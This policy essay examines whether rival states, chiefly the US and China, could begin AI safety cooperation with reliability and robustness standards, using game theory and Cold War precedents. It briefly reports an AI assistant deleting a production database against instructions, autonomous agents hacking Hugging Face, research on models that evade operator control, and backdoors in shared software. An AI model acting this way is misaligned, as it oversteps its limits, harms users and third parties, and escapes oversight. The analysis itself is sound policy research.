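# Reliability and robustness standards as a starting point for AI safety cooperation between rival states

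## The proposal and the terms it uses

Some researchers and former officials propose that rival states, above all the United States and China, begin cooperating on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) by working on reliability and robustness. These are technical questions about whether a system does what it should and keeps doing so when conditions change. Supporters choose them because they seem less political than arms limits, export controls or disputes over values.

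MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) set out a concrete agenda for the idea in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They wrote it for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in July 2026, two months after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI. They advised the two governments to use the talks to exchange best practice on three risks that both could treat as technical problems. The first is models that help with cyberattacks, and the second is models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use. The third is reliability failures, meaning hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), defective code and mistaken recommendations, where these could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Experts from each side would explain how they test for these risks before a model's release and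 how they reduce them.

MacCarthy and Schonander also deliberately exclude from the talks US export controls on AI chips, Chinese access to the strongest American models, and any pressure on China to give up open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Each side would adopt a safety measure because it thought the measure was in its own interest, not as part of a negotiation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on AI development in both countries, but MacCarthy and Schonander reject this as arms control. They would follow the example of the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, without either government making its own restraint depend on the other's.

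### Low politics and high politics

The choice of agenda draws on the distinction between low and high politics in international relations. Low politics covers matters such as transport, health or technical standards, which states do not treat as affecting their survival or power. High politics covers war, security and relative power. Hoffmann (1966), in *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, used the distinction to explain why European integration had stalled. He argued that governments would bargain over farming and trade but kept control of foreign policy and defence.

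AI reliability does not obviously belong on the low side. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, sorts AI risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunction, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and children. Xiao calls misuse perhaps the most promising area for cooperation and systemic risk perhaps the least politically sensitive. Xiao does not describe malfunction, which includes reliability failures, in either way, but does see room there for agreement on testing methods and incident reporting.

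A technical standard is an agreed document that fixes terms, test methods or requirements. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Governments long treated technical standards as low politics, but Rühlig (2021), in *China, Europe and the New Power Competition over Technical Standards*, found that they were becoming a subject of power rivalry, partly because China and the United States were competing over key technologies.

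### Reliability and its neighbours

A system's specification sets out what the system should and should not do. Reliability is how consistently the system meets its specification under expected conditions. Robustness is how well the system maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change, by chance or by attack.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of failures of reliability and robustness. An AI assistant from the software company Replit failed on reliability when it deleted a production database, the live data a service runs on, despite instructions not to. An AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) lacks robustness if it can carry out "cancel my subscription" but fails at "end my plan". Usage of the two terms varies, and this paper counts robustness as one part of reliability and does not cover deliberate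 attacks.

Security, misuse and alignment are related but separate problems. Security means keeping outsiders from stealing a system or tampering with it. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, has breached its security even if the model never makes a mistake. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, found worry about such theft in both American and Chinese documents. Misuse is harm that a person does with a working system. If a model gives a terrorist correct instructions for a biological weapon, its reliability is part of the danger. Alignment means that a system pursues the aims its makers and users intend. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, wants the two countries to share ways of testing whether a model can deliberately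 evade its human operator's control. A model that did so would be misaligned even if it made no errors in its ordinary work.

These categories overlap. The Replit assistant broke an explicit instruction, which could count as unreliability or misalignment depending on why it happened. An input that an attacker has crafted to make a model fail involves both robustness and security. The distinctions still matter for judging the proposal. Two of the three entries on MacCarthy and Schonander's list are misuse, and a government's willingness to talk about terrorists and bioweapons is weak evidence that it will talk about defective code.

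### Who does the talking

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, and include the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on. Track 1.5 talks bring officials and private experts together. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* gives the example of a China-US dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included think-tank experts, retired officials and serving officers. Track 2 talks are for private experts only. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run such a dialogue on AI since 2019, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes its most tangible product, a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side.

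### The proposal of 2019

The idea predates today's chatbots. In 2019 Imbrie and Kania published *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They wrote about military AI in the United States, China and Russia. They feared that armed forces would rush to field unsafe, untested or unreliable systems to get ahead, and that accidents or misread signals would then set off an escalation nobody wanted.

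A shorter version, which CSET also published, sets out the steps in order. The three powers would start with common definitions, then share best practices and support joint research on topics such as standards for checking the systems in autonomous vehicles. Meanwhile, Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings would discuss problems such as robustness to a change of context. Common testing methods would follow, and eventually talks between the militaries. If this went well, the powers might even share techniques that prevent accidents, as the United States offered to do during the Cold War with the permissive action link, a lock against unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, draws from the report the general lesson that starting with small, concrete and tractable issues builds the trust needed to tackle larger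 ones.

Imbrie and Kania wrote that the main drawback of their proposal is that collaboration on safety may make machine learning more reliable, and a competitor could then deploy AI-enabled military systems more quickly and effectively. How serious this drawback is depends on how much each country cares about reliability when it fields a weapon, a question they expressly left for others to study. Help with reliability mainly prevents accidents if a military would deploy an unreliable system anyway, but it speeds up deployment if unreliability is what holds that military back.

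Later writers still advised starting small, but on different subjects. After Presidents Biden and Xi announced a channel for AI consultations in November 2023, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended focusing on several concrete, tractable issues and warned that the talks could otherwise turn into a ritual airing of grievances. By 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander focused more on general-purpose models than on weapons. They had also dropped Imbrie and Kania's 2019 demand that dialogues with China on AI safety address censorship, surveillance and the persecution of the Uighurs.

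### The argument in six premises

Supporters seldom set out the whole argument, and some of them would reject a part of it. In full it has six premises:

1. Each side gains if the other's AI is reliable.
2. Experts can define and measure reliability.
3. There are bodies in which both sides take part.
4. Agreement on reliability does not need agreement on values.
5. Sharing the work does not give the rival a decisive gain.
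6. Agreement on reliability leads on to harder matters.

The case for shared gains (premise 1) starts from risks that cross borders. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites permissive action links to suggest that the United States may again wish to make its competitors safer for the sake of its own safety. Many failures, however, have only local effects. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, supports cooperation but points out that when a self-driving car malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco, the damage is local and each country can handle it through its own regulations and liability system. Castro would limit cooperation to risks such as bioweapons, automated cyberattacks and failures that cascade through digital systems, which would exclude much of everyday reliability from the proposal. A harder objection is that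 some policy makers, as ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* acknowledges, regard China itself as the top AI safety risk and so have little reason to want Chinese systems to work well.

Siddiqui and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on definition and measurement (premise 2). They coded 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents and graded how far the two countries' understanding of each risk overlapped. Only two risks showed strong overlap, poor reliability and limited transparency towards users. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines reliability as "the ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", and a Chinese ministry and a think tank connected with it use the word in a similar way. Lack of robustness showed only moderate overlap, because it was unclear whether Chinese sources used the same definition. The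 evidence for the reliability finding is limited, since Siddiqui and colleagues cite a single NIST document for the American side and collected their material in April 2024, before the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Even with a shared definition, two governments can disagree on what a system is required to do, or on which test would show that it does so.

The obvious candidates for shared bodies (premise 3) are the international standards organisations, where American and Chinese experts sit on the same committees. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created exemptions so that American companies could work with Chinese entities on standards. But China was not among the members when governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to share research and testing practice, and MacCarthy and Schonander regret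 its omission.

Castro states the separation from values (premise 4) most plainly, arguing that joint tests and shared incident records require technical competence and coordination but not trust or political alignment. Each country would keep its own laws, as countries have done with genetically modified crops and stem-cell research. Imbrie and Kania were less sure that the technical part can be separated so cleanly. They observed that the Chinese approach to AI safety appears to cover effects on social stability as well as the reliability and "controllability" of systems. Defining reliability raises the same problem, because a specification can include rules about what a system must not say. A chatbot that answers political questions and one that refuses them could then be equally reliable, each by its own specification.

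The worry about helping a rival (premise 5) goes back to a drawback that Imbrie and Kania named. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divide it into four risks. Joint work could push forward the most advanced AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular to catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides build. They conclude that research on verification (ways to check claims about AI) and on shared protocols may suit rivals best.

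Sheehan would decide such cases by the ratio of safety gains to capability gains. For illustration, if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Reliability is an awkward case for this rule because an agent that stops deleting databases is safer, but a company or an army can also give it more work for the same reason.

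The last step, from reliability to harder matters (premise 6), relies on what scholars of integration call spillover, in which cooperation on one matter leads to cooperation on another. China Focus' essay applies the idea to research, with joint technical work and a common vocabulary laying the foundation for governments to coordinate policy once the political climate allows it. Hoffmann's 1966 article attacked this kind of reasoning. Hoffmann wrote that the planners of European unity expected to eat up sovereignty leaf by leaf, like an artichoke, but that governments grow more watchful as the leaves come off and the heart gets closer. He argued that no state accepts a loss on a vital issue just because it has gained on lesser ones.

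### A weak version and a strong version

The six premises support two claims. The weak version is that cooperation on reliability is worth having for its own sake, because fewer systems fail and each side knows more about the other's precautions. The strong version, the only one that needs premise 6, adds that this cooperation is an entry point to later agreements, which account for much of its value.

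Sheehan states the weak version most clearly, calling it "AI safety in parallel". The United States and China would each make their own systems safer out of self-interest, with limited exchanges on threats and tests, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. This version also relies less on the other premises. A regular meeting can replace a shared standards body, and neither side has to rely on the other to keep a promise. Sheehan expects some confidence that counterparts understand the risks, but not trust. The result would be modest, though, and Sheehan grants that it might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

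Imbrie and Kania's sequence belongs to the strong version because it ends in talks between militaries. MacCarthy and Schonander mostly favor the weak version, but they allow that the dialogue might come to include red lines and limits on the release of models after a gradual process has restored a minimum of trust. They also suggest that the talks could grow over time into a wider international network without regulatory powers.

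If two rivals shared a safety technique and had fewer accidents but never agreed on anything larger, their history would support the weak version and count against the strong one. The strong version also has an internal tension, because it needs reliability to be far enough from the contest for power that rivals can agree on it, but close enough that agreeing changes how they deal with that contest.

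## Whether rivals share an interest in each other's AI being reliable

The first premise of the argument for starting with reliability is that each side gains if the other's AI is reliable. Two governments can share this interest and still fail to act on it, because each would rather leave the work to the other or because one objects to how much the other gains. They can also share it and need no agreement, if each would do the work anyway. Scholars of international relations have debated these possibilities since the Second World War, beginning with the theory that technical cooperation would change politics.

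### Functionalism and spillover

The economist David Mitrany set out that theory, functionalism, in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He believed that specialised international organisations, in which experts handled one practical task at a time, could multiply until they transformed world politics, as Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005) recount in *Transformations in World Politics*. He drew the model partly from business. Rosenboim (2013), in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, shows that Mitrany saw private cooperation across borders as the foundation of a new world order and hoped its practices would spread to public life. *A Working Peace System* still has admirers, but *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a rereading of Mitrany, argues that he took too rational a view of how states behave and had too much faith that experts could settle political conflicts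 by debate.

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, supplied the political mechanism that Mitrany had lacked, known as spillover. Governments give a common body one task, then discover that the body cannot succeed without also dealing with related ones. Its officials and the interest groups that benefit press for wider powers, and governments end up settling their quarrels by granting them. Haas based the idea on the European Coal and Steel Community, which the French planner Jean Monnet persuaded six countries to form. Monnet chose coal and steel because any future war between France and Germany would need them.

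AI differs from coal and steel, whose history seems to favour cooperation even on something this sensitive. Coal and steel were in decline, and Ruggie and colleagues point out that working together could reduce each government's adjustment costs. AI is growing, and Washington and Beijing have both made it a national priority. Haas also thought cooperation most likely where domestic welfare matters more than national power, where organised groups can press for it, and where the task can be separated from power and status. He allowed that political systems other than pluralist democracies might have equivalents. Even so, the United States and China have no common body with its own officials who could push for more cooperation, and AI is hard to separate from power.

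Outside Europe, Haas coded more than forty years of conventions from the International Labour Organization, a world body that sets labour standards, and found few of the effects he had predicted. In Europe, integration stalled under President de Gaulle of France, and Haas twice declared his approach obsolescent in the 1970s. But integration picked up again in the following decade and led to a common currency. Spillover did occur, but it took decades and the countries involved were mostly allies.

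Hoffmann explained why cooperation on welfare might not spill over into vital matters. Governments will accept uncertain results and occasional losses on welfare as long as they expect to gain overall. On vital matters they prefer to rely on themselves, even at some risk, and disputes over these can also damage cooperation on lesser matters. Hoffmann added that building cooperation through spillover suits small states best, because welfare makes up more of their politics and they gain less from bargaining between governments. By that reasoning, the two strongest powers are the least promising pair for this approach.

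### Agreeing on a test and doing the work

Haas and Hoffmann disagreed about where cooperation leads. Whether it can begin depends on what each side gains by keeping or breaking an agreement. Stein (1982) analysed these incentives with simple games in *Coordination and collaboration*. In a coordination problem, all sides gain from choosing the same rule, and none gains by leaving it afterwards. In a collaboration problem, all sides gain from an agreement, but each gains more by breaking it.

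Suppose the United States and China would both benefit from a common method of testing AI agents. The United States prefers method A and China prefers method B, perhaps because each already uses its own. In the table, the first number in each cell is the American gain and the second is the Chinese gain.

| | China uses A | China uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **US uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

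If both use A, China gets 2 and would get 0 by switching to B, so it stays. The United States gets 3 and has even less reason to switch. Agreement on B is stable in the same way. Stein calls such agreements self-enforcing because a state that leaves hurts itself immediately, however the others respond, so neither side needs inspectors.

The two sides still have to settle on one method, and talking helps with this. If they could not talk, each might choose at random. In equilibrium, each would pick its own favourite three times in five, so they would end up with different methods 52 percent of the time. Each would gain 1.2 on average, less than the 2 that either would get by accepting the other's favourite.

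Safety work that costs money and delays a product's release can benefit both rivals if both do it but hurt a rival that does it alone. Suppose each side's work means a loss of 3 for that side but prevents accidents that would have meant a loss of 2 for each side. If both do the work, each avoids a loss of 4 and takes a loss of 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one does it, that side loses 1 overall, and the other gains 2 without doing any work.

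| | China does the work | China skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **US does the work** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **US skips it** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The United States gains 1 by skipping the work whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore skip it and get 0, although each would get 1 if both did the work. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to do the work does not remove it, because each side still gains by breaking the agreement. Stein concluded that collaboration needs formal arrangements to watch for cheating and secure compliance.

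Repetition can help rivals cooperate. Suppose each side does the work every year until it catches the other skipping, and then stops for good. A side that cheats gains 2 once and nothing afterwards, while an honest side gains 1 every year. Neither side gains by cheating as long as it values next year's gain at least half as much as this year's. But this works only if each can see what the other is doing, as Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) stress in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a review of research on international rules. Stein still doubted that repetition would help, because states worry about their survival and do not treat the game as endless, and because the stakes may be so high that neither dares to go first.

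Stein's doubt is a reason to start with something small. Jervis (1978) showed in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is more likely when a state loses little by being cheated and gains little by cheating. Two governments that exchange a few test results risk far less than two that promise to hold back their best models.

The dilemma also depends on how much of the benefit goes to the country that does the work. If the same work saved that country 4 and its rival 2, it would be worth its cost of 3 whatever the rival did. Each side would do it on its own, as in Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel". Much everyday reliability work probably fits this case. A company whose agent deletes its customers' databases will lose customers, so it has a reason to fix the agent even without a treaty.

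Agreeing on common definitions, test methods and incident categories is therefore mostly a coordination problem. Delaying a release to run more tests, or keeping an unreliable agent out of a power grid while a competitor deploys one, is a collaboration problem when much of the benefit goes to others. Incident reporting involves both. The two sides can agree on a reporting form because both gain from comparable records, but each would prefer to read about the other's failures without disclosing its own, and a joint reporting standard would not change that.

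Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, objected to sorting problems into separate games, since leaders typically have to bargain over the terms of an agreement and then enforce it. Incident reports support his argument. The classification still helps show which half of the problem a technical committee can solve, since engineers are much better placed to choose a test than to make a government run it.

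Hasenclever and colleagues describe a more hopeful case, the assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. Cooperation can then fail only if one side wrongly believes that the other would cheat or doubts that it will act rationally. Their example is the rules by which the superpowers tried to prevent accidental war. If American and Chinese leaders both believe that unreliable AI endangers them, talks that show each side that the other believes this could achieve a good deal without inspectors. Michael Zürn, whose work they review, ranked assurance problems as the easiest to settle, followed by coordination problems and then collaboration problems.

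Some evidence supports the ranking. A team at Tübingen studied thirteen issues, most of them in East-West relations before 1989, and found that the type of game mattered a great deal to whether and when the parties agreed on rules. Hasenclever and colleagues concede that the study had methodological limits. Because the parties eventually agreed on rules for all thirteen issues, the study cannot show how often rivals with the same kind of problem never agree.

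### Gains measured against the rival's

In both games each side cares only about its own payoff. Realists, who put power at the centre of international politics, reply that a state also looks at its relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that optimists about international institutions had misunderstood this obstacle. Grieco's formula for it is

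U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how strongly the state minds a gap between them. U is the value of the deal to the state once it has taken the gap into account. When k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain.

Under an agreement on test method A, the United States gains 3 and China gains 2. For China, U = 2 − k(3 − 2), or 2 − k. The agreement is worth 1 to China if k is 1 and nothing if k is 2. If k exceeds 2, China refuses, even though it would have gained 2. For the United States, U = 3 − k(2 − 3), or 3 + k, so the same sensitivity makes the agreement more attractive to the state that gains more. If k exceeds 2 for both states, China rejects A, the United States rejects B, and each continues to use its own method.

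The two sides could solve this by agreeing on method A for one kind of test and method B for another of the same importance. Each would then gain 5 in total, and with no gap between their gains, k would no longer matter. The hard part would be persuading both sides that the two halves of the bargain were equal.

Relative gains do more damage in the game about costly safety work because they increase both the temptation to cheat and the fear of being cheated. With k at only 1, a side that skips the work while its rival does it values the result at 5 instead of 2, since it has also pulled ahead, and its rival values it at −4 instead of −1.

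Scholars disagree about how often relative gains determine whether states cooperate. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the original problem is not a prisoner's dilemma, and even less when there are more than two competitors. The test-method example is consistent with this, because a k above 2 is a strong preference. A state with that preference would give up more than two units of its own gain to reduce its rival's lead by one. Grieco replied in Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993) that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal's finding about the number of competitors has limited relevance to the United States and China, since each regards the other as its main competitor in AI.

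The value of k can vary by subject. Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, tied a state's concern for relative gains to its circumstances instead of treating it as a fixed preference. A government might care little if its rival's hospital software became more dependable, but a great deal if its rival's targeting software did. Hasenclever and colleagues report a study of East-West conflicts that supports this distinction. The two blocs agreed more readily on goods that each valued for their own sake, as people value butter, than on goods like guns, whose worth depends on how many the other side has. Conflicts over values were also hard to settle.

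Statements about AI in 2026 suggest that k is well above zero. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, as writing that everyone, including Americans, would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. It also quotes George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, as saying that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in their competition. But neither man was talking about test methods, and a state can fear its rival's lead in AI without caring much about who wrote the test.

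A deal that both sides accept can still favour one side. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner (1991) studied radio, telecommunications and satellite observation, where states mostly knew that they would gain from common rules. They disagreed about which rules to choose, because one side could do better only if another did worse. Krasner found that relative power decided the outcome, and that the rules changed as power shifted. Where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles, as in radio broadcasting, they agreed on no rules. They did agree on rules for sharing radio frequencies, because no state could solve that problem alone.

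Two countries can test the same AI model by different methods and both learn something, unlike two radio stations on one frequency, which drown each other out. The zeros in the first table may therefore be too low. If China gained 2.5 from using its own method alone, it would reject method A, which gives it only 2, even if k were zero. Separate methods would still add costs for any company that had to pass both tests, so the strongest demand for a common method may come from exporters rather than security officials.

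### Which failures reach the other country

How much a state gains from a rival's AI being reliable depends on where failures cause harm. In November 2025, Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, most directly challenged the broad claim that rivals share this interest, arguing that a faulty self-driving car harms only the country where it drives. Castro said the same of biased algorithms, privacy breaches and deepfakes in domestic politics, and argued for cooperating only on failures whose harm crosses borders.

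In terms of the second game, Castro's faulty car is a case where the country that does the safety work gets nearly all the benefit. China has a strong reason to make cars safe in Shenzhen, and the United States gains almost nothing when it does. This is a good argument against treating all unreliability as a shared problem, but it applies only when the people who make a system live in the same country as the people it harms.

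Trade in AI gives the United States a clear interest in the reliability of Chinese AI. In 2026 the chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were running Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and use. When an American company builds a service on one of these models, a flaw left by the Chinese developer can directly harm American customers.

That interest does not by itself require cooperation with China. The American company can test, alter or replace its copy of the model, and Washington can restrict its use, without asking Beijing. Information from the developer about known faults would make testing cheaper, but much of it could come through ordinary publication. The interest is also weaker for China, because Chinese companies have less access to the strongest American models.

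In July 2026, a swarm of some 700 autonomous agents from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. This breach is harder to fit into Castro's local category, because an agent that can break into another company's computers over the internet can do so abroad as easily as at home. Regulators in the country where the agent was built may learn of the attack only when the victim does. Lim and Kok report that calls for independent safety evaluations and common global standards grew more urgent after the breach.

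The case is limited evidence about the United States and China because the agents did not attack a Chinese target, and whether their conduct was a failure of reliability or of alignment depends on why they did it. But it does show that AI agents can harm people who never chose to use them. Hugging Face could not protect itself by declining to buy OpenAI's product, the way a car buyer can by picking a safer brand.

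Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team first tried to fight the attack with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open model from China instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A platform under attack from American agents therefore depended on a Chinese model that worked. The American models presumably refused because their safeguards were designed to block requests that look like hacking, so the defenders needed a different specification rather than more consistent models.

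A malfunction can also matter to a rival it doesn't directly harm, if the rival mistakes it for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, published an essay expressing concern that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments will find it harder to tell technical failure from unintended escalation or deliberate attack. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had made a similar argument in 2022, contrasting a poor film recommendation, which anyone can tolerate, with an AI accident in a military setting where people have little information and are under pressure. In such a setting, each side wants the other's systems to behave predictably, though it may not want them to perform well in combat.

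Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that a system for notifying each other of AI incidents would require only an acknowledgement of "shared vulnerabilities", not strategic trust. This fits the assurance game, since a government that has just had an accident usually wants its rival to know it was an accident. The incentive to disclose is weaker when the failure is embarrassing or exposes a weakness the rival could exploit.

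Castro suggests that local failures could also spread through public opinion. A major failure in either country might bring a global backlash, sweeping restrictions and duplicate tests in third countries, which would slow both countries down. This is in tension with the claim that a car crash in Shenzhen is only Shenzhen's concern, because a bad enough crash could damage confidence in self-driving cars everywhere. But if buyers blame Chinese cars rather than self-driving cars in general, American makers gain from the crash. Castro offers no evidence on which reaction is more common.

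Lists of the AI dangers that governments agree on include little about ordinary unreliability. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, names four: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control. Only the last is mainly about a system failing its operators, and the commentary calls it the most debated and the hardest to define.

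The case for a shared interest is complicated because the AI failures that matter most to a rival occur where cooperation is harder. Unreliable office software is politically easy to discuss, but its failures mostly harm its own users, whose suppliers and governments already have reason to fix it. A rival has a much larger stake in preventing an autonomous agent from attacking foreign networks or a weapon from malfunctioning in a crisis, but these are also the uses of AI where each government is most likely to measure its gains against the other's.

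## Earlier technical agreements between rivals

Rival states have cooperated before on matters as sensitive as the most dangerous uses of AI. They have reached agreements on warships operating near each other, nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons. Supporters of AI safety cooperation often cite these agreements, most of which date from the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. The agreements differ widely in what the two sides promised, what they told each other and how long the arrangement lasted.

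### Incidents at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and ships and aircraft from both navies made threatening moves at close range. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two navies' leaders signed the resulting Incidents at Sea Agreement during the Moscow summit of May 1972. It bars simulated attacks, launching objects at the other side's ships and shining lights on their bridges. It also requires ships on surveillance to keep a safe distance. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that the agreement doesn't affect the size or weaponry of either navy. Naval staffs negotiated it in only two sessions of nine days each. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to the talks being practical and away from political attention.

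The agreement sets no minimum distance between ships or aircraft. The Soviets wanted one, but the US Navy insisted on the ordinary rules of navigation. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, argues that an agreement was possible only because the Soviets accepted general rules of conduct, with a promise that the two sides could revisit the issue later. They never settled it, and in 2016 the head of the Russian parliament's defence committee still complained that the agreement set no minimum distance.

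The two navies relied on a procedure instead of a number, reporting incidents to each other through the naval attachés at their embassies and meeting once a year to review them. Each could check the other's conduct without inspectors because its own crews were there when a violation happened.

This procedure had its hardest early test after Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against postponement. Cifrino said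 that the Soviets might call it a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for the violations. The Americans went to Moscow but refused the usual lavish hospitality, and the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In 1983 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was responsible for one of the two navies and gave no counts, so this is not independent evidence that the agreement caused the decline. But he described specific changes on both sides, which is more evidence than there is for most agreements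 of this kind.

Dangerous encounters still happened. Soviet ships bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988, in a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters. After Russian jets flew close to an American destroyer and an American reconnaissance plane in April 2016, Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, called such events rare hiccups in a 44-year-old accord. In November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft. The two navies had met for a review that July, although Congress had restricted military cooperation with Russia over Ukraine. The U.S. Navy says they skipped the 2020 review because of the pandemic and then met again. Crane, in *US and Russia agree to restart military-to-military talks*, reports that the two countries suspended high-level military contacts shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022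 and agreed to restart them only in 2026.

The United States and China have a weaker counterpart, a 1998 agreement to consult each other on military safety at sea. It did not prevent a collision in April 2001 between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, after which China held the American crew for eleven days. China cancelled the consultations in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in 2024. The Soviet and American navies, by contrast, kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

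*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* opposes modeling a U.S.-China agreement on the U.S.-Soviet one. It argues that Washington and Moscow both wanted free access to the world's oceans, but that American and Chinese readings of the law of the sea cannot be reconciled. If so, disputes about safe conduct would repeatedly turn into disputes about whether the American ship had any right to be there. The paper also objects that such an agreement would raise the standing of China's navy, a concern unrelated to safety.

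### Locks on nuclear weapons

In June 1962, President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (The White House, 1962) required code locks, known as permissive action links, on all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. American officials feared that an ally or a rogue officer might use a weapon without permission. They also had reason to want the Soviet Union to take the same precaution, since a Soviet officer acting alone could start a war too.

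Accounts differ on what the United States told the Soviets. Bucknall and colleagues write that it shared basic designs in the early 1960s, and that it could do so because the first devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about weapons. Other accounts date an American offer of the technology to 1971, and Imbrie and Kania write only that the United States offered to share it. The difference matters for AI because telling a rival that a kind of safeguard exists and is worth having reveals much less than sharing a design.

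The Soviets promised nothing in return, and the Americans had no way of checking whether they installed the locks. Adoption was slow even in the United States. In 1981 about half of American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that crews would always have them, which would have removed almost all the benefit of the safeguard. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which does not quite contradict Blair's claim.

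In the early 1990s China asked for help with the technology, and the Clinton administration refused for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a *New York Times* report on a similar debate about Pakistan. Many government nuclear experts wanted to share the devices because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was especially vulnerable to terrorists, but State Department officials ruled that this would break both American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Pakistanis suspected that American devices might contain a secret "kill switch".

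The United States helped France with its nuclear weapons without directly transferring design information. French scientists described their own designs, and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track. This "negative guidance" could suit AI safety, because an expert can warn that a method will fail without explaining what works. But France was an ally, and a rival might reasonably wonder whether the warnings were honest.

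RAND concludes that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Because help with safety could also strengthen a rival's AI, RAND suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management procedures or incident reporting instead. That advice fits poorly with a proposal that begins with technical work on reliability, though common procedures and incident categories would suit both the advice and the proposal.

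### Civil aviation

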